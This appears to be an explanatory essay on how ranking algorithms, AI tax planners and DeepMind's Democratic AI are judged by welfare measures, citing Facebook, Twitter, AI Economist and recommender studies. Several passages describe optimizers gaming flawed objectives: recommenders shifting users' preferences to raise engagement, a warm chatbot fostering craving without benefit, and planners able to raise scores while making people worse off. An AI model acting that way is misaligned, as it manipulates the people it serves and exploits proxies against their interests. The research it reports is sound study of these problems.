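These complaints came from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and parties that run nasty campaigns have a reason to blame Facebook rather than themselves. Politics in Spain was already bitter because of the conflict over Catalan independence. But the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to provoke arguments, and Facebook's researchers came to similar conclusions from the company's data.

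None of this shows that users' wellbeing fell. Stray pointed out in 2020 that Facebook had published no evaluation of whether the change had improved it. The link between interaction and wellbeing came from earlier research on how people used social media, done before publishers were rewarded for starting arguments. Long arguments with strangers count as active use, but the researchers were probably not thinking of them.

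### Fixes that Facebook made and refused

The weight of the angry-face emoji was one of the clearest faults in the formula. An angry face counted five times as much as a like, even though Zuckerberg had acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike. An employee had asked in advance whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook eventually cut the weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

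Other fixes were less effective. When its software classified a post as harmful, Facebook could halve the post's score. But some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

The most contested repair concerned long chains of reshares. The formula favoured posts that people were likely to keep passing on, often to users who didn't know the original author. In early tests, weakening this part of the formula reduced the spread of false information, and Facebook made the change for political and health content in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the score that Facebook had introduced to serve wellbeing.

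Facebook defended the original change. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some ways, and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage. In 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades, and that research still showed the benefits of engaging with friends and family. The spokesperson was right about the divisions, but Facebook's staff had made a narrower criticism, that the formula rewarded anger.

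In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?". Its author answered "probably", because people used Facebook less whenever the company turned ranking off. But the author also argued that ranking had made friendship on the site less meaningful. When software hides dull posts, users can add near-strangers without having to see everything they post, so they collect contacts they don't care about and share less with them. People may use a ranked feed more without benefiting from it, so the drop in use can't settle whether ranking is good.

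### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues studied this question with 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with the chronological one to estimate what the ranking added.

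The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

| Rating by participants | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
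| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Across all topics, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets their behaviour and their stated preferences conflicted.

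The stated preferences may not have been the right ones. Someone may tell a researcher that they dislike political insults in order to sound respectable. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past most of them. The audit is good evidence that the ranking promoted political tweets that people said they didn't want, but it didn't measure whether those tweets made their lives worse.

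### Ranking by stated preference

An alternative is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each participant's roughly 20 tweets. A tweet got 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed a new feed, and they were happier, less angry and less partisan than the tweets in Twitter's feed.

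But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer tweets by Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans as before. Giving people what they say they want might therefore reinforce the views they already hold.

Using only 20 tweets may have exaggerated this, since there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the new feed was much less hostile and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. They also mention an earlier study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to members of their own race or religion. People may be more willing to admit preferring their own party than preferring their own race.

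A small study of young Americans was more encouraging about political balance. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave participants one minute to scroll through an imitation feed of eight posts. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. In interviews, each participant also chose from 15 posts to arrange a feed for one of three imaginary people. On average, these feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ordered by total engagement did, and were about as politically mixed.

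The final sample was only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues had excluded four others who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The participants were also choosing for someone else from a collection the researchers had balanced in advance. People may recommend a balanced mix of news that they would never choose for themselves. The Twitter audit is better evidence on this point because it surveyed a larger group about their own feeds.

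Stated preferences also depend on what people know. Two of the 20 participants wanted to build a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, and they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts, as an engagement ranking would.

Collecting stated preferences is also difficult, since few users want to answer a question about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method in which users rate broad values in a questionnaire, and their answers are converted into weights for ranking their Twitter feeds. This takes users much less effort than rating every post, but someone who values tolerance may still disagree with how the software classifies tweets as expressing it.

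### Apps that people would pay to be rid of

Economists can test whether people benefit from a social network by paying some of them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. These users spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarized, and reported higher wellbeing.

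After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and put a lower price on it. Perhaps they had learned that life without Facebook was better than they expected, or perhaps they had lost a habit. Either way, the price they had put on it before the experiment was a poor guide to what it did for them. Even so, a gain in average wellbeing doesn't mean everyone should quit. Leaving Facebook also reduced people's knowledge of the news, a loss that a wellbeing question might not measure.

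That experiment removed individuals from Facebook while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if everyone left together. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students and used a payment procedure that rewards honest answers. The students first said how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then answered the same question assuming that the other participants at their university were also being paid to leave. Finally, they said how much they valued having all participating students, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

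| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, the average student gains $55 from four weeks of TikTok. By the last measure, the same student would be $24 better off if nobody on campus used it. The usual measure compares using TikTok with being left out of it, when the relevant comparison is with a campus where it doesn't exist. In symbols,

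S = M − N,

where S is the usual surplus, M is what the student gains from the product's existence, and N is how the student would feel as a non-user while others carried on, compared with a world without the product. For TikTok, S is 55 and M is −24, so N is −24 − 55 = −79. Being the one student without TikTok feels as bad as losing $79, and people will use a product that makes them worse off by $24 to avoid that. Asked why they used an app they wished did not exist, most often they mentioned the fear of missing out.

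A general dislike of technology companies or other people's phone habits can't explain the whole result. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which put little pressure on anyone who doesn't use them, and users placed a high value on the existence of those apps. But only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to escape, so the trap may be less common among other users. Non-users suffer too. When *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) included students who were not on TikTok, the average amount that students would pay for everyone to leave it rose from $24 to $43.

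The same problem affects Collis and Brynjolfsson's $97 billion estimate for generative AI, because people priced giving it up while others kept it. If some of them use it mainly to keep up with colleagues who use it, the estimate is too high.

An optimizer that maximizes what people would pay to keep a service can raise that amount by improving the service or by making life worse for people who don't have it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from owners of other phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones. Some teenagers dread being the green one in a group chat, and that fear can increase iPhone sales even if the phone doesn't improve.

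### An optimizer that changes what people want

A ranking system that plans ahead could also change users' preferences, which we have so far treated as fixed. Suppose a user gets 6 units of enjoyment from an essay and 4 from a video of people quarrelling, but would get 9 from each quarrel after 30 days of watching nothing else. At one item a day for 100 days, essays produce 600 units and quarrels produce 30 × 4 + 70 × 9 = 750. A system that maximizes each day's enjoyment separately will show her essays, while one that maximizes the 100-day total will show her quarrels so that she comes to prefer them.

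Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more content matches them, so a system that optimizes long-term engagement can increase it by shifting users towards those preferences. In their simulation, such a system drove all users' tastes towards the same point. A system that optimized only for the next choice did this too, though less strongly, so a ranking system can shift preferences without long-term planning.

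To detect such shifts, Carroll and colleagues value users' choices by the preferences those users would have had without the system's influence. The simplest version uses their original preferences, which would give the woman in the example 100 × 4 = 400 units from the quarrels. The system records 750, and the gap of 350 is a warning that it has changed her preferences. When they wrote, nobody had measured how much real systems manipulated preferences in this way.

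The best evidence since then comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. It also made them more likely to follow conservative accounts. The experiment found no effect on wellbeing or on which party people identified with.

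Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Users kept following the accounts they had found through it, so it still influenced their chronological feeds. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched ranking off, found no effect on political attitudes. It also makes Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit harder to interpret, because its baseline was a chronological feed of accounts that the ranking may have helped people find. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could account for part of the difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off.

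The experiment shows that a deployed system can change people's opinions and choices. X's software promoted conservative posts, and some users came to agree with them. The experiment does not show that the software changed people to make them easier to satisfy, and nobody has shown publicly that a deployed ranking system learned to change users' preferences because doing so increases engagement.

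A change in the ranking system can also easily look like a change in users' tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users became more engaged and stayed that way after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the ranking software had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and kept showing them different content. Their tastes may not have changed much.

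Chatbots could influence preferences more directly, because they talk to people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of a language model to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in future AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who talked to the cold versions.

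Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Some people would fall into that group by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The researchers chose the warmth, so the trial doesn't show that training would lead a system to this strategy. But developers often train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, the measure on which the warm versions looked best. Such training could unintentionally produce a chatbot that people crave without benefiting from it.

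An AI planner that judged welfare by people's choices could do the same across a whole economy. It could create cravings that are easy to satisfy, like those of the addict in Parfit's example, and count satisfying them as a gain. Using stated preferences or votes would not remove the incentive, since the feed on X changed what people told researchers as well as whom they followed. Judging the results by people's original preferences would block this strategy, but it would also count against a planner that taught children to love reading. Carroll and colleagues call that version of their test very crude, because people's tastes change naturally. They propose instead estimating how someone's preferences would have developed if software had shown them content at random, but nobody can observe those preferences to check the estimate.

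## An explicit welfare formula: the AI Economist and its successors

The designers of a simulated economy write each worker's preferences as a formula, so they don't have to estimate what people would have wanted without the software's influence. They also choose a social welfare function, which turns the situations of all individuals into one score for society, and train a planner to maximize it. The simulation computes the score exactly, so the planner can't raise it by rewording a survey or inventing investment figures. But the formula may still describe welfare poorly.

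The best-known planner of this kind is the AI Economist, which a team led by researchers at the software company Salesforce built to design income taxes. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described the first version in *The AI Economist* (2020) and published a fuller study under the same main title in 2022.

### Workers who gather, trade and build

In the main version, four simulated workers live on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. They collect wood and stone, which grow back at random, and can sell them to each other. A worker who has one unit of each can build a house and earns between 10 and 30 coins for it, depending on skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building take effort. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The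 planner can see what workers earn and own, but not how skilled they are.

Each worker tries to maximize

utility = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins after tax and L is the total effort spent. The number η (eta) sets how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 0.5, for example, a worker's first 100 coins add 20 units of utility and the next 100 add only about 8. All workers have the same η and the same effort costs, so they differ mainly in skill and in where they start.

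The workers and the planner are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward, and gradually shift toward the actions that earned more. A worker's reward is the change in its own utility, and the planner's is the change in social welfare. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. If heavy taxes arrive before the workers have learned to earn anything, they may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced effort costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimize.

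The workers learned to specialize, though nobody assigned them jobs. The less skilled gathered wood and stone and sold them to the most skilled, who built the houses.

### Two formulas for social welfare

Zheng and colleagues trained separate planners on two different objectives. The first is a weighted average of the workers' utilities:

welfare = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ω_N u_N.

Each weight ω is inversely proportional to the worker's coins, and the weights add up to 1. A worker with 100 coins therefore counts four times as much as one with 400.

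The second objective ignores utility:

welfare = equality × productivity = [1 − G × N / (N − 1)] × total coins.

Here N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index of their coins. The factor N / (N − 1) makes equality exactly 0 when one worker has all the coins. If four workers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins, G is 0.25, equality is 0.67, and the score is 667.

Multiplying out the second formula for four workers gives

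score = 2 × poorest worker's coins + 4/3 × second poorest's + 2/3 × third poorest's + 0 × richest's.

This objective is far more egalitarian than GDP, because a coin that the richest worker earns and keeps adds nothing to the score. But like GDP, it has no term for effort.

### Results against the Saez tax

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, the leading theoretical guide to setting income tax. For people earning z, it recommends

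tax rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + α × e).

In this formula, g is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people who earn more than z, and α is larger when many people earn about z and few earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. With g at 0.4, α at 2 and e at 0.3, the tax rate is 50%. If people respond twice as strongly, the rate falls to 33%.

The formula assumes a simple economy in which everyone decides once how much to work. In a simulation of such an economy with 100 workers, the AI planner learned almost the same tax rates as the formula gives. The simulation was a useful check on the planner because the right rates were already known.

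In the world of wood and stone, the planner did better than the formula. These are its approximate gains on one map.

| Number of workers | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The first column is the fairer comparison. Zheng and colleagues used the elasticity that gave the Saez formula its best score, but the formula isn't designed to maximize equality × productivity, so beating it on that objective is less impressive.

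The formula fell short partly because it treats each worker's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. In the simulation, a higher tax on the top builder's income led that builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income even though they didn't pay the higher tax. An ordinary statistical estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87, but the Saez tax worked best with a value of about 3.

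With four workers, the planner's own schedule looked odd, with the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest just below and just above that range. Schedules for the two objectives were similar with four workers but differed with ten, when the planner set lower rates overall for equality × productivity. Zheng and colleagues say the simulations are too complex for an intuitive explanation. One possible reason is that taxes discourage work, which reduces the coins workers earn but also saves them effort, and only the utility objective includes that effort.

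The ranking of existing taxes also depended on the objective. The Saez tax always scored higher than a version of the American federal income tax on weighted utility, but the American tax often scored higher on equality × productivity.

### How the workers gamed the tax

High-earning workers also learned to reduce their tax bills by alternating between years of high and low income. This was not tax evasion, because the simulation doesn't let workers hide income. As an invented example, suppose the tax is 60% on the first 150 coins a worker earns in a year and 20% on anything above that. A builder who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 180 in total. One who earns 300 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 90 + 30 = 120.

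This gaming appeared under the Saez tax and the AI planner's tax, both of which lowered the rate on some higher incomes. It did not appear under the American schedule, where rates only rise with income, so workers pay more tax if their earnings are uneven. The AI planner lost revenue to gaming but still collected more than the other tax systems. It trained alongside workers who were learning to exploit its taxes, which gave it a chance to adapt that a planner trained on fixed historical data would not have had.

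### Twice the work for 30% more income

Suppose each of the four workers has 100 coins, so equality is 1 and the second objective gives a score of 400. If each then works twice as long and ends up with 130 coins, equality is still 1 and the score rises by 30%, to 520.

The workers may well be worse off. With η at 0.5, the extra 30 coins add about 2.8 units to each worker's utility. If their original effort reduced that utility by 8 units, doubling the effort takes away another 8, and each worker's utility falls from 10 to 4.8. The first objective would include this loss in full because it subtracts effort, while the second would show its largest improvement in the example so far.

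The planner in the AI Economist couldn't order this, because it controls only tax rates and the workers choose their own hours. It can push in that direction by taxing less, which makes work pay better and shrinks the payment that everyone receives from the revenue, but workers still stop when more effort isn't worth it to them. The planner's limited powers protect them, not its objective. A planner that could also set minimum working hours could directly raise its score while making workers worse off.

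### Planners built on language models

More recent planners use language models, which take a written description of the economy and output a decision. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker has a short biography and an earning power drawn from American census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers choose how many hours to work each week, and the planner adjusts the tax brackets after seeing how they respond.

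In the main test, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% compared with the American federal schedule, and a Saez schedule that the researchers had tuned by trial and error raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions, but the tuned Saez schedule did better in both comparisons they report. They started the tuning from the AI planner's schedule, so the result doesn't show that economists could have done as well without the planner.

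The 93% is also hard to interpret. In this test, workers lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and the language model judges their satisfaction from their biographies. Getting a single tax bracket wrong can halve a worker's utility. For one worker whose progress the researchers plot, the planner eventually removed nearly all of this penalty. Some of the gain may therefore come from satisfying the invented workers' opinions about tax, which were part of the set-up.

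The formula itself has a stranger fault, which is that a planner could raise the score by making people poorer. Karten and colleagues divide each worker's utility by that worker's income before tax and add up the results, without scaling the weights to add up to 1. If η is again 0.5 and we ignore tax and effort, a worker with an income of 100 has a utility of 18 and contributes 18 / 100 = 0.18 to the score. If the same worker's income falls to 25, utility drops to 8 but the contribution rises to 8 / 25 = 0.32. Karten and colleagues' planner probably didn't exploit this, since incomes before tax stayed stable in the run they describe, but a more thorough optimizer might. Zheng and colleagues' scaled weights prevent a general fall in income from raising the score in this way.

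Other recent planners kept the equality × productivity objective. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months and measured productivity by average wealth. Its language-model planner beat the Saez tax, the American tax and an economy without taxes in the long run. Inflation settled at about 8%, higher than under the Saez tax, but the score has no term for inflation. Inflation could even raise the score if the simulation counts wealth in current prices. At 8% a year, prices more than double in ten years, so measured wealth could double without anyone being able to buy more.

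In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the AI Economist's simulation to test a planner that infers workers' hidden skills from their behaviour. The planner achieved more equality than a standard learning method at about the same productivity. The researchers define social welfare as the sum of the workers' own rewards, which fall with effort, but for the tax experiment they report only equality, productivity and the product of the two.

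The newest of these systems aims to raise GDP. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a simulator in which to test tax policies before choosing one. Fitted to real household and national data, the simulator forecast output and consumption in 2024 to within 0.8% of the actual figures. Simulated GDP in 2025 was about 9% higher when the language model used the simulator than when it decided directly, and about 10% higher in a scenario with an epidemic. But the simulator was worse at predicting how individuals would change their working hours. That weakness matters in a tool for raising GDP, because GDP doesn't account for lost leisure.

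### Testing a planner on a score it did not maximize

The obvious test for a planner trained on equality × productivity is to check how it affected the workers' utility. The simulation already calculates utility, so the test would take almost no extra work. In the main text of their 2022 article, Zheng and colleagues report equality and productivity for the planner trained on utility, but they don't report utility for the planner trained on equality × productivity. None of the four later studies includes a separate check on welfare in its main results. Such a check does exist for a planner that managed a simulated pandemic.

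The closest thing to it in tax design is an experiment with real people in the 2020 paper. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans online to play a simplified version of the game in groups of four. Each round lasted five minutes, and players with higher utility earned more real money. They faced four tax systems in random order. One was a schedule that the AI planner had developed with simulated workers while maximizing equality × productivity. The researchers called it the "Camelback" because its rates rise and fall like a camel's humps.

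The Camelback schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality × productivity. It produced significantly higher utility, weighted towards the poorer players, than the Saez tax, the American tax or no tax. So the one available test showed no conflict between the planner's score and a measure that includes effort.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

- The researchers picked the schedule from several candidates, and it had already done well on both measures in simulations. The second measure was therefore not a complete surprise.
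- Players could not trade, because the researchers found no trading screen that people could use easily. Only building cost effort, so there was less effort for a planner to overlook.
- The analysis left out 14 of the 125 rounds because the players earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total. Many of these rounds had connection problems or inactive players, but productivity is also part of the score, so a tax that discouraged people from playing could have looked better than it was.

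People also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and some tried to trap their rivals in corners. The simulated workers had not learned to do this, probably because they profited from trading with one another.

### Manski's criticism of convenient formulas

Testing a planner on a second formula helps only if that formula is closer to what people want. Economists often choose what the economist Charles Manski calls pragmatic welfare functions, based on guesses about society's values, some evidence about preferences, and a wish to keep the mathematics manageable. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) admits to using them too, but worries that they are often "remote from the actual heterogeneous preferences of society".

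Income tax is one of Manski's main examples. Since the economist James Mirrlees's work in 1971, income tax theory has mostly assumed that everyone values money and free time in the same way and that people differ only in how much they can earn. The AI Economist's workers follow this pattern. Real people also differ in how they value money and free time, and even the direction of their response to a tax is uncertain. When taxes rise, one person may work less because work pays less, while another works more to keep up with the mortgage. In an earlier draft of the paper, Manski repeats his 2014 conclusion that economists don't know enough about people's preferences to evaluate income taxes credibly.

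People may also care about more than their own money and leisure. Some would accept a lower income in exchange for a more equal society, and others would object to a tax that treats similar people differently. Equality × productivity gives weight to equality, but the researchers chose how much. Manski also warns that economists sometimes choose a welfare function because it justifies a policy they already favour. The AI Economist results show how easy this would be, since supporters of the American tax and of the Saez tax could each find a formula on which their tax often wins.

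Economists traditionally used simple formulas partly because they had to solve the equations. Machine learning makes this less necessary, as Zheng and colleagues point out that their planner can learn to maximize almost any objective. Researchers could give each simulated worker different preferences, estimated from surveys. Most have instead kept the AI Economist's formulas or similar ones, perhaps because a shared score makes it easy to show that a new planner outperforms an old one.

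Better data on preferences would not settle how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Manski suggests asking people how they would weigh them, but concedes that they would disagree and that a planner would need another rule for combining their answers.

Uncertainty about the effects of policies is another problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a research programme that began because welfare economics had failed to deal with it. This uncertainty matters for the AI Economist. In some versions of its simulation, a river divides the workers, and only one side has both wood and stone. The planner taxes incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84 if the two most skilled workers live on the richer side, and at higher rates if they live on the other side. To choose between these policies, a government would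 have to know which version its own country resembled.

### No known use by governments

As of early December 2026, no public record shows a government setting taxes with a planner of this kind. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not endorse their tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2022 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They warned that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system. They also saw a practical obstacle, because a tax whose rates go up and down for no obvious reason is hard to explain to taxpayers. In November 2026, Mi and colleagues still described their simulator as a first step.

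Governments sometimes use explicit welfare formulas without an AI planner. Manski cites Britain's National Health Service, which uses quality-adjusted life years to help decide which treatments to pay for. He thinks this method also relies on questionable assumptions, but he admires the effort to measure what people prefer. The method's values for different states of health come from surveys in which people choose between those states, whereas the AI tax planners use values that researchers wrote into the simulation.

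## Majority votes: DeepMind's Democratic AI experiment

Researchers can let the people affected try two policies and vote for the one they prefer, and train an AI system to design policies that win. Voters can consider money, fairness or anything else they care about, and nobody has to turn those concerns into a welfare formula.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave an AI the objective of winning people's votes. The AI refereed a game that these people played online for real money, whereas the AI Economist set taxes for simulated workers.

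### The investment game

Four people play together for ten rounds. One of them, the head player, receives 10 coins every round. The other three all receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, which stays fixed for the whole game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the referee divides it among the players.

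If the referee divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, because the coin grows to 1.6 and four people share it. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing. Koster and colleagues call equal division the strict egalitarian rule. Under their libertarian rule, players get back 1.6 times what they put in, so nobody can live off the others, but the head player stays ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards people for the share of their own coins that they contribute:

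payout = fund after growth × own share contributed / sum of all four players' shares.

Suppose the head player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and the other three players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each other player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
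| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, this head player would have earned more by keeping all 10 coins. Real head players did contribute less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone to share.

After ten practice rounds with equal division, the players spent ten rounds with each of two referees and voted for one of them. They then played four more rounds with one of the two. Each referee's chance of returning equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less. The players had to learn from experience how the AI divided the fund.

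### Simulated players and simulated votes

Training the AI took about 20 million votes, far more than people could cast, so the researchers recorded people playing 4,809 ten-round games and trained neural networks to imitate them. Each network predicted how much a player would contribute next, based on what everyone had contributed and received so far.

A simple formula supplied the votes. In the recorded games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much a referee had paid them relative to the coins they started with. The formula was

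probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B))),

where R_A is the player's total payout under referee A divided by their coins per round, and R_B is the same for referee B. If A pays 4 coins more than B over the whole game, a player who gets 4 coins a round votes for A with a probability of 80%. For a player who gets 10 coins a round, the probability is only 64%. An AI that wanted votes therefore had a reason to favour poorer players.

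The researchers trained the AI by reinforcement learning, with simulated votes as its reward. In training, it competed against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament of simulated elections among simple rules. They then tested the AI on new players, used the results to improve the simulation, and retrained the AI.

The AI optimized a formula for votes rather than real votes, and the formula had no term for fairness or for what other players received. The real votes held later were a proper test because they could have gone against the AI.

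### The AI's rule and how it did

The AI learned a stricter version of the liberal egalitarian rule. It paid people according to the share of their coins that they contributed, but those who put in less than about half got almost nothing back. Payouts depended only on the current round, so players were not penalized for having been selfish in earlier rounds.

Each player voted once. The AI's rule won a majority against every rival.

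| Rival referee | Players | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| AI trained on self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They were more reluctant than the AI to give the head player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously.

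The AI's rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but the vote varied somewhat. An earlier draft, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues' *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), breaks the votes down by how many coins the three other players received.

| Coins for each of the other players | Real share for the AI's rule | Share predicted by the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
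| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The AI's rule lost the vote in the most unequal groups, where the simulation had predicted a narrow win. Koster and colleagues pool the two most unequal conditions and report no reliable difference between the rules. Using simulated voters produced a popular rule, but the simulation was poor at predicting which groups would prefer it.

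A second system, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar rule with fewer assumptions. It started with a random rule and improved it through elections against copies of itself, using data from 1,656 people. The simulated voters could respond to everyone's contributions and payouts, not just their own. The AI again learned to give almost nothing to people who contributed little. Its rule won 54.3% of real votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

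### Outvoting the minority

Majority voting ignores how much each person gains or loses. If a policy gives three people one coin each and takes ten from a fourth, it wins by three votes to one, although the group is seven coins poorer.

In unequal groups, one AI tried to win votes by paying out mainly to the three poorer players, who could always outvote the head player. It had been trained on simulated players that acted only to increase their own returns. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share, and most people voted for the Democratic AI rule instead.

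That result is less reassuring than it seems, because the head player was protected by being able to withhold money that the others needed. A minority of people who need expensive medical treatment has nothing similar to withhold. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority and harm a minority, but think this is less of a problem in their game because the outnumbered player was the rich one. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective. Someone would then have to decide which interests to protect and how strongly, even though voting was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

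Researchers also have to decide who votes. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this line of work, in which neural networks design auctions, taxes and rules for sharing resources. Several of them ran the original experiment, and they acknowledge that recruiting from a crowdsourcing platform and applying simple majority rule could disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views.

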